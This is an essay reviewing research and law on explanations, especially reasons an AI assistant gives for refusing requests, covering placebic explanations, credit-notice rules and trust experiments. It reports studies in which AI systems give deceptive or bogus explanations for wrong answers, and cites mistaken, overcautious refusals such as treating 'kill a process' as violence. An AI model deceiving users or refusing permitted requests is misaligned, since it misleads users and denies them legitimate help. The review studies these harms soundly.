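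Their own study, of 11.8 million moderation messages from 2021 to 2025, does not settle this either. The researchers count users as compliant if they neither post much less afterwards nor have an unusually high share of later posts removed. This improves on counting removals alone, which would treat a user who stops posting as a success. But a user who learns which words to avoid, and keeps breaking the rule undetected, still counts as compliant. The researchers also found that longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 language effects they tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the detailed findings may not be reliable.

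An experiment on Reddit may show the same problem. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) compared users who received guidance about a community's rules before posting with a control group that received none. The guidance cut removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, by 34.9%. Removals by human moderators did not fall detectably, and among users who submitted a post, they rose by 17.7%. One plausible explanation is that the guidance helped some people write posts that passed the filter but still broke a rule that a human could recognise. The experiment is still better evidence that specific information changes what people do than the observational studies are, although users received the guidance before a refusal rather than after one.

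Users could learn to get past an assistant's rules in the same way. A refusal explanation is informative if it shows that the assistant refuses any message containing a certain word, whether or not the developer wanted users to know this.

### A legal rule against empty reasons

Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they turn people down, and some reasons are not legally acceptable. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the two aims of this requirement. Lenders who knew they would have to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and rejected applicants would learn where their credit status fell short. The second aim is close to the idea of an informative reason.

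Regulation B, which puts the law into practice, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes it, a statement that the decision was based on "the creditor's internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is insufficient. A lender therefore can't give only the equivalent of "this request goes against our policies" as its explanation.

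The stated reasons must also be the real ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored, including every factor that was a principal reason. Lenders may not simply pick the nearest item on a standard form. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation (CustomsMobile copy, last checked for updates on August 24, 2026) gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions. That lender must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, an applicant with excellent references from a finance company would not know what went wrong.

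The rule requires less detail about how a factor counted. A notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It may also cite "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. Someone who has lived at the same address for eight years could use the first reason to discover that the lender had recorded eight months. But applicants can't learn from either reason what would be enough, so both are more useful for finding errors than for predicting the next decision.

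There can also be more than one accurate reason. Under the commentary, a lender may choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose the points were as follows:

| | Length of residence | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant | 8 | 22 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 25 |
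| Average of all applicants | 12 | 30 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 12 points short on residence and 3 on employment, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 4 points short on residence and 8 on employment, so employment is the main reason. Both explanations are accurate, but the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one they were given.

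European law puts more weight on how the decision works. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check, and she asked how the check had used her data. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

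That suggestion is close to counterfactual simulatability. A customer might learn from a US notice that her income counted against her, and from an explanation of the kind the European court had in mind that she would have passed with 200 euros more a month. The American duty has the advantage that lenders must either send the reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The European right depends on a person knowing enough to ask, and a company can ask an authority or court to weigh its trade secrets against that right.

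Regulation B covers applications for credit, and the European right covers automated decisions that use someone's personal data and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Neither was written for chatbot refusals, but both can be applied to the carer's example. Under the American rule, "the child's age" would be an adequate explanation if age was the actual reason, whereas "Our policy doesn't allow this" would not. Under the European approach, the assistant would ideally add that it would answer the same question about an adult. A lender with a scorecard can look up which factors lowered the score, but a language model has no scorecard to check when it refuses.

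## Experiments that give AI users meaningless explanations

Since 2019, researchers have tested whether users of AI systems respond to empty reasons as people did at the copier. In most of these experiments, everyone gets the same kind of output, but some people also see a real explanation, others see an empty, random or invented one, and often a third group sees none. If people trust the system more with a meaningless explanation than with none, the mere presence of an explanation has an effect. If they trust it even more with a real one, the content matters too. A study that compares only real explanations with none can't separate these effects.

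The systems recommended meals, labelled pictures or answered questions. None refused a request, so their users had an output to look at as well as an explanation.

### A nutrition app and 30 people

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother with a mock-up nutrition app that gave fixed recommendations. In the scenario, the mother wanted to lose a few kilograms. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that didn't affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

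Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten read empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten learned how the algorithm used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate the calories and nutrients she needed, and how certain the system was of its recommendation.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
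|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed that they did | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Said the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues concluded that empty explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. Their data provide stronger evidence that giving an empty explanation had a different effect from giving none. For the first row of the table, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.005 for two against nine, although this was only one of ten questions.

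It is much harder to show that real and meaningless explanations have similar effects. Four people chose the salad in each group that received explanations, but each group had only ten people. The standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, so the true rates could differ by more than 40 points in either direction. To show that two rates near 40% are within 10 points of each other, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group. Twice as many people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm when the explanations were real. This could be chance, but it gives little reason to think the two kinds of explanation are equivalent.

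The supposedly empty explanation also included a claim about the result. It said that the user would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason given adds nothing, but the claim was relevant because the mother had said she would eat salad if the result depended on it. Three people who rejected the salad said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with it. Some of those who accepted it may have responded to this claim rather than to the form of an explanation.

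### Whether users notice

In other experiments, meaningless explanations did not raise trust, and sometimes lowered it. This may be partly because some are easy to recognise as meaningless.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels that supposedly came from a computer program. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. Some students also saw highlighted areas meant to explain each label. The meaningful highlights covered features such as eyes, ears and paws, and the meaningless ones mostly covered background and nondescript patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the program would label each of 50 new pictures correctly.

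Students who had seen meaningless highlights expected significantly more mistakes than students who had seen meaningful highlights or none, even though the program had been equally accurate for all three groups. Students who had seen meaningful highlights did not expect higher accuracy than those who had seen none. Students without highlights had judged the program's accuracy about right, so the meaningless highlights made students too pessimistic.

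Nourani and colleagues point out that a highlight on the grass could still be faithful, because a real program may have learned to use the grass. Users might then distrust an accurate system because its explanation correctly showed how it worked. A refusal reason can have the same problem. If a keyword filter had blocked the carer's question, the true reason would sound absurd to her.

People also differ in what they notice. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, a website that recommended maths exercises. The real explanation was that the exercise matched the pupil's level, with a prediction of how many attempts the pupil would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. The placebo was that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". One pupil complained that Wiski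 said nothing more than this, while another wrote that since the algorithm recommended the exercise, "I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who had received no explanation thought they had received one.

The placebo did not significantly change any of the pupils' trust ratings. Real explanations did better than both the placebo and no explanation on a combined trust score, but not on a single direct question about trust. With 12 or 13 pupils per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate placebo effect, so it conflicts with the nutrition study less than their opposite conclusions suggest.

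A fluent, specific explanation is harder to recognize as meaningless than a circular one. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The researchers call these explanations "bogus" because they sound plausible but have no connection to how the prediction was made.

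Some of these explanations included praise for the singer's emotive delivery or the upbeat tempo, although the participants had been told that the system had only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant remarked on this. Of the 23 people who answered a question about plausibility, only two called the explanations implausible, and one noticed that they contradicted each other. A language model's refusal reasons are usually fluent too, so they probably resemble these explanations more than they resemble highlighted grass.

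Comparison may make a bad explanation easier to recognise. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people ranked a language model's responses and reported less trust in those where researchers had told the model to lie about its reasoning. A user whose request is refused normally sees only one explanation, so they have nothing to compare it with.

### Random citations and the people who check them

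Sometimes users can discover that an explanation is meaningless only by checking it, as a 2025 experiment shows. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations that the researchers took at random from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and users could hover over it to see the web address.

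Ding and colleagues report that people gave answers higher trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, when the answers had citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The statistical test for the number of citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

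Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%. They trusted answers less when they checked. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged a rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. The researchers did not assign people at random to check, so this does not show that checking removed the unearned trust. Someone who already doubts an answer is more likely to look at its sources, so some of the distrust may have come first. An experiment that required half the participants to look at the citations could settle whether checking lowers trust.

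Most refusal reasons have no source to check, and many users may not read the reason closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers hid an instruction inside one of the system's explanations, and 87% of the participants who saw it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the advice and explanation together.

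The hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the system agreed with the choice every participant had already made, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people made their final decision in roughly half the time when the system agreed with them. A refusal always goes against what the user wanted, so people may read the reason for it more carefully than these figures suggest.

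### Mistakes in plain view

Users can also judge a system by any mistakes they see it make. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this with programs that classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive. One program was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third 3%, because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Each participant judged 15 tweets alone, then judged the same tweets again alongside one of the programs. The explanations highlighted either the four words that had most influenced the program or four random words.

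The random words were somewhat informative. When the researchers gave the programs only those four words, the programs reached their original verdict about three quarters of the time, compared with half by guessing. With the most influential words instead, they did so at least 97% of the time.

The table shows results for the 286 participants with valid data. The last column shows how often participants switched to the program's answer when they had judged a tweet correctly and the program was wrong.

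| Program's accuracy | Highlighted words | Average self-reported trust | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. No explanation made up for the errors of the program that was nearly always wrong, and random highlights lowered trust in the moderately accurate one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because users saw both obvious mistakes and nonsensical reasons for them.

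These users could read each tweet and judge for themselves, just as the students in the picture experiment could see whether an animal was a cat. Users of the nutrition app could not tell whether salad was the best lunch, and there the empty explanation seemed to raise trust. The visibility of mistakes is a plausible reason for the difference, though three studies with different tasks can't prove it. It suggests that refusals are closer to the nutrition app, because users can rarely see that a refusal is mistaken and so have less evidence to weigh against an empty reason. Experiments on explanations attached to wrong answers test this more directly.

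### What people report and what they do

The last column of the table also suggests that reported trust may not predict behaviour. With the most accurate program, people reported the most trust when they saw no explanation, but they were also the least likely to accept its mistakes. They accepted its mistakes most often when they saw the influential words, even though that explanation was faithful. However, the program made so few mistakes that each person had at most about one chance to be misled, and each group had only around 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

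The Eurovision study found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the system, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. But the group that saw explanations reported more trust, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how willing the groups were to switch.

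The placebo had no clear effect on the maths pupils' reported trust, but those who saw it accepted more of the recommended exercises than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.039). Ooge and colleagues used a one-sided test here, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.08. Pupils also lose very little by accepting an exercise, so this result is closer to the small favours at the copier than to giving up on a question that matters.

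Attention to explanations is a poor substitute for measuring whether people accept advice or feel confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. People said they valued the explanations, but they accepted no more of the system's advice and were no more confident in their decisions. The paper suggests that the explanations worked as reassurance, much like placebic ones. That would explain the eye movements, but reassurance would probably have raised confidence too.

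### Satisfaction and understanding

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) directly measured whether explanations taught people anything, which trust and compliance don't show. In the experiment, 189 people in the United States chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each one, and then took a test of ten new cases without help.

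A third of the participants saw only the answers during practice. Another third also read placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest read what the researchers call actionable explanations, which gave a usable rule. For the same case, they read that the person was expected to live long and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments.

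| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, whose explanations produced no detectable learning. The actionable group's advantage over the group without explanations fell just short of significance on this measure (p = 0.07), but was significant for the bonus payments that participants earned for accurate answers.

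Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that explained the answers. Here the researchers tested for similarity properly, counting a difference of less than half a point on a seven-point scale as equivalent, and the data just met that standard (p = 0.048). A developer relying on this kind of satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that worked.

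The researchers had also expected people to be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but this did not happen. The group without explanations had no agent to rate, so this comparison used questions about how well the practice had prepared people for the test. The study therefore gives no evidence that the placebic explanations were reassuring, although they were clearly uninformative.

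The test of new cases comes closer than any trust rating to measuring what an informative refusal reason should do. But participants learned how pensions work rather than what the AI system would do next.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. The models estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be, given the correct explanation of the forecast, one written for a different week, or none. They were right 47.9% of the time with the correct explanation, 45.8% with the wrong one and 45.0% with none, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, respectively. These results fit the concern about placebic explanations, but they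 are weak evidence about people.

The effect of an empty reason may also depend on who seems to be giving it. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. A 2022 study by Lee and colleagues is closer to refusals because it concerned the removal of online comments. In that study, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Neither study tested whether users would respond to an assistant that apologises and writes "I" as they would to a human or as they would to a machine.

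## Experiments on explanations of right and wrong AI answers

Comparing a real explanation with an empty one can show whether the content matters, but not whether people use it to catch mistakes. To test that, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, give explanations to only some participants, and record which answers each person follows. They measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that people accept.

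This design works only if the system is wrong fairly often. If 95% of its answers are right, someone who agrees with all of them will score almost as well as someone who checks each one. In several recent experiments, researchers therefore made half the answers wrong.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

H is the percentage of right AI answers that people follow, and F is the percentage of wrong AI answers that they follow. People who can tell right answers from wrong ones have a high H and a low F. An explanation that only persuades raises both, because it makes people more willing to follow an answer whether it is right or wrong.

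Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights, turns these percentages into a measure of discrimination, d', and a measure of general willingness to accept, c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a standard normal score, the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. The score for 50% is 0, for 84% about 1 and for 16% about −1. d' is 0 if people follow right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if they follow wrong answers more often. A lower c means people accept answers more readily.

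Here is an invented example:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Persuasive explanation | 84% | 69% | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Informative explanation | 77% | 40% | 0.99 | −0.24 |

The persuasive explanation raises H by 15 points and F by 19, but d' stays the same, so people get no better at telling which answers to trust. With the informative explanation, they accept about as many answers as they did with no explanation, but more of those answers are right.

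Many studies report only how often people reach the correct answer in the end. For questions with two possible answers, this accuracy also depends on r, the share of the system's answers that are right:

accuracy = r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − F)

If the system is right 90% of the time, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 67% to 79%, while the informative one raises it only to 75%. If the system is right half the time, the persuasive explanation lowers accuracy from 59.5% to 57.5%, while the informative one raises it to 68.5%. A study of a very accurate system can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look better than an informative one.

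### Early experiments and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using AI systems about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who had AI support saw how confident the system was, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with explanations and 89% with the confidence score alone.

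These averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they agree with an AI, such as having them wait before they see its explanation. These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During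 Decision-Making*, point out that people also followed fewer right answers. H and F both fell, so at least part of the effect was a general reluctance to accept the AI's answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a different account of why explanations so often fail. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it carefully. In simplified form, a person will check an answer when

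p × L > k

where p is the chance that checking exposes a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost, and k is the effort of checking. An explanation can lower k or raise p. If it does neither, people should be expected to ignore it or take it on trust.

Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not affect overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, which took more effort to solve alone. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when people earned more for a correct answer. Mazes suit the theory because people can check a route even if they could not find it themselves.

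### When a language model explains its wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions that most people cannot answer from memory. They had help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write explanations justifying the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

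The percentages below are from the experiment, and d' and c follow from them.

| What came with the answer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants therefore tended to find the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

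Explanations raised both H and F. Discrimination improved by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The change in c was about three standard errors, so the evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept answers is much stronger. Sources were more useful because they raised H and lowered F, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

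Participants rated the quality of the justification almost the same for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale), so their ratings didn't help identify mistakes. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer was wrong, 28% wanted to ask one if it had an explanation, compared with 65% if it had no explanation or sources. If explanations for refusals have the same effect, they could discourage the questions that would reveal a mistaken refusal.

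The benefit of sources probably depended on their quality. These links were real and mostly accurate, but Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When people clicked after a wrong AI answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't, but more careful people may have been more likely to click.

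Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations were contradictory, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, users will also have this clue less often.

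### Length, confidence and false claims

A longer explanation can persuade people without telling them anything useful about whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1.

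The models' internal probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies, and a Bayesian comparison gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

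When the reply said "I am not sure" for a low internal model probability and "I am sure" for a high one, people's estimates followed the truth more closely and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation based on real responses. Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the probability, and did not give anyone a full set of matched replies.

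The matched wording did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most participants did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted with a better one. This would matter less after a refusal, because someone who rightly doubts a refusal can ask again or look elsewhere without already knowing the answer.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how much more convincing an explanation makes a wrong AI verdict. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

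A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably less misled. People who said they knew more about the topic were more likely to believe a false headline when the system explained why it was supposedly true.

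Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but they had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already believe, which leaves less room for change. Explanations whose facts did not logically support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines, with belief about 0.35 points lower, but there was no clear effect for true headlines.

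In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) showed 300 people health statements and AI verdicts, half of them wrong. More than half of the people who saw only a verdict, with no explanation, moved their rating towards it. Receiving a verdict often had a larger effect than the kind of explanation that came with it. A refusal without a reason might similarly persuade some users that their request was dangerous.

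### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading a trace helps people spot wrong answers. High school graduates judged answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

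The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument written afterwards for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
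| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments persuaded people without informing them. Their data don't support such a sharp distinction. Traces raised H by about 15 points and barely changed F, so d' was about as high as with the two-sided explanations. The difference in c is clearer, since people who read traces accepted more answers overall.

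Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two values of d' has a standard error of roughly 0.25. Even the largest gain in d', from 0.16 with no explanation to 0.57 with traces, could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

The researchers also calculated false trust, the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other groups. Despite the paper's warnings, reading any of the explanations seems to have been at least slightly better than reading none.

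People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces, although the arguments had nothing to do with how it did so. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Users could likewise rate a refusal reason highly because it had stopped them from looking for a mistake.

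### Errors that people could have found

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, tested explanations that contained evidence of the system's mistakes. In the study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job, using the applicants' CVs and a score from an AI system. For three applicants, the score was 40% lower than it should have been. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores were wrong too, so that good English might count against an applicant. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV and notice the errors.

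People did distrust the wrong scores. Their own ratings differed from the system's by 26.9 points on average when the system's score was wrong and by 14.7 points when it was accurate. But people who had seen charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who had not (p = 0.003). The charts made no detectable difference for accurate scores. This is equivalent to a rise in F with no change in H, so the explanations made people worse at telling wrong scores from accurate ones.

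The charts also raised people's belief that they understood the system, from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. Hunsicker and colleagues found the harmful effect in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction about explanations had failed, and tested only one kind of chart. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that people will find a mistake if the explanation makes it visible. Comparing five bars with a CV takes effort, and a chart that looks informative may make that effort seem unnecessary.

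### What meta-analyses can settle

In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined many experiments and found that people did better at classification tasks with explained AI support, but that the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The estimated effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias, but hardly with the type of explanation.

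*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a later meta-analysis by Haag covering 4,589 participants, compares people who had explained AI support with people who had no AI support. This comparison can show whether AI support with explanations is useful, but it can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the answer. Average performance also mixes discrimination with willingness to accept, as the accuracy formula shows. To learn whether explanations help people catch mistakes, a meta-analysis would need H and F separately for groups with and without explanations.

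### When explanations improved discrimination

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Both need an explanation that tends to look different when the system is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong)

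The last fraction compares how often the system would give such an explanation for a right answer and for a wrong one. If it would do so equally often, the fraction is 1 and the reader has no reason to change their mind. People who gave Theta's right and wrong explanations the same ratings were roughly in this position. Accurate sources, contradictions and honest statements of doubt can move the fraction away from 1 if the reader notices them.

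The table lists what seemed to help and what a refusal could offer instead.

| What helped | Evidence | Possible equivalent in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking took less effort than doing the task | Less overreliance in difficult mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A statement of the facts about the request that the assistant relied on |
| Links led to accurate evidence | Higher H and lower F (Kim and colleagues) | A link to the exact rule, or to the sources that conflict |
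| Contradictions appeared in some wrong explanations | Lower F, from three explanations (Kim and colleagues) | A stated ground that visibly doesn't fit the request |
| Wording matched the system's confidence | Better discrimination in a simulation (Steyvers and colleagues) | A statement of how close the request was to the limit |
| The explanation argued both sides | Higher H and lower F, but only 25 people per group (Palod and colleagues) | The circumstances in which the assistant would have answered |

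### Checking a refusal without an answer

A refused user has no answer to check, but can sometimes check what the assistant assumed about the request. The carer, for example, could tell that the assistant had her seven-year-old's age wrong. The exam participants were less able to spot mistakes because they knew less about the problems than the model did. A specific reason could therefore be most useful when the assistant has misunderstood the request. If a programmer asks how to kill a process (a running program) and the assistant replies that it won't help with violence, the programmer can see the mistake immediately.

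When a refusal cites harm, the user often lacks the knowledge to check that claim. If an assistant won't tell a chemistry student about a reaction because the details could help someone make a poison, p in the formula for checking is close to zero, and even great effort won't raise it much. The student can judge only whether the reason sounds plausible, and the experiments with language models suggest that plausible explanations tend to make people accept right and wrong outputs alike.

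A link to the rule could help, but only if the rule is specific. A general policy page could accompany any refusal, right or mistaken, so it wouldn't help the user judge whether this one was correct. If the rule excludes dosing advice for children under six, the carer can see that it doesn't apply to her seven-year-old. Many users would not open the link, though, so it would be better for the assistant to state the relevant part of the rule in its reply.

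Statements of confidence are harder to apply to refusals. Steyvers and colleagues could use the models' internal probabilities because these were higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. A developer would need a similar score that distinguished right refusals from mistaken ones, and none of these experiments tested one. Without such a score, "I'm fairly sure this would be unsafe" might persuade users without helping them judge whether the refusal was right.

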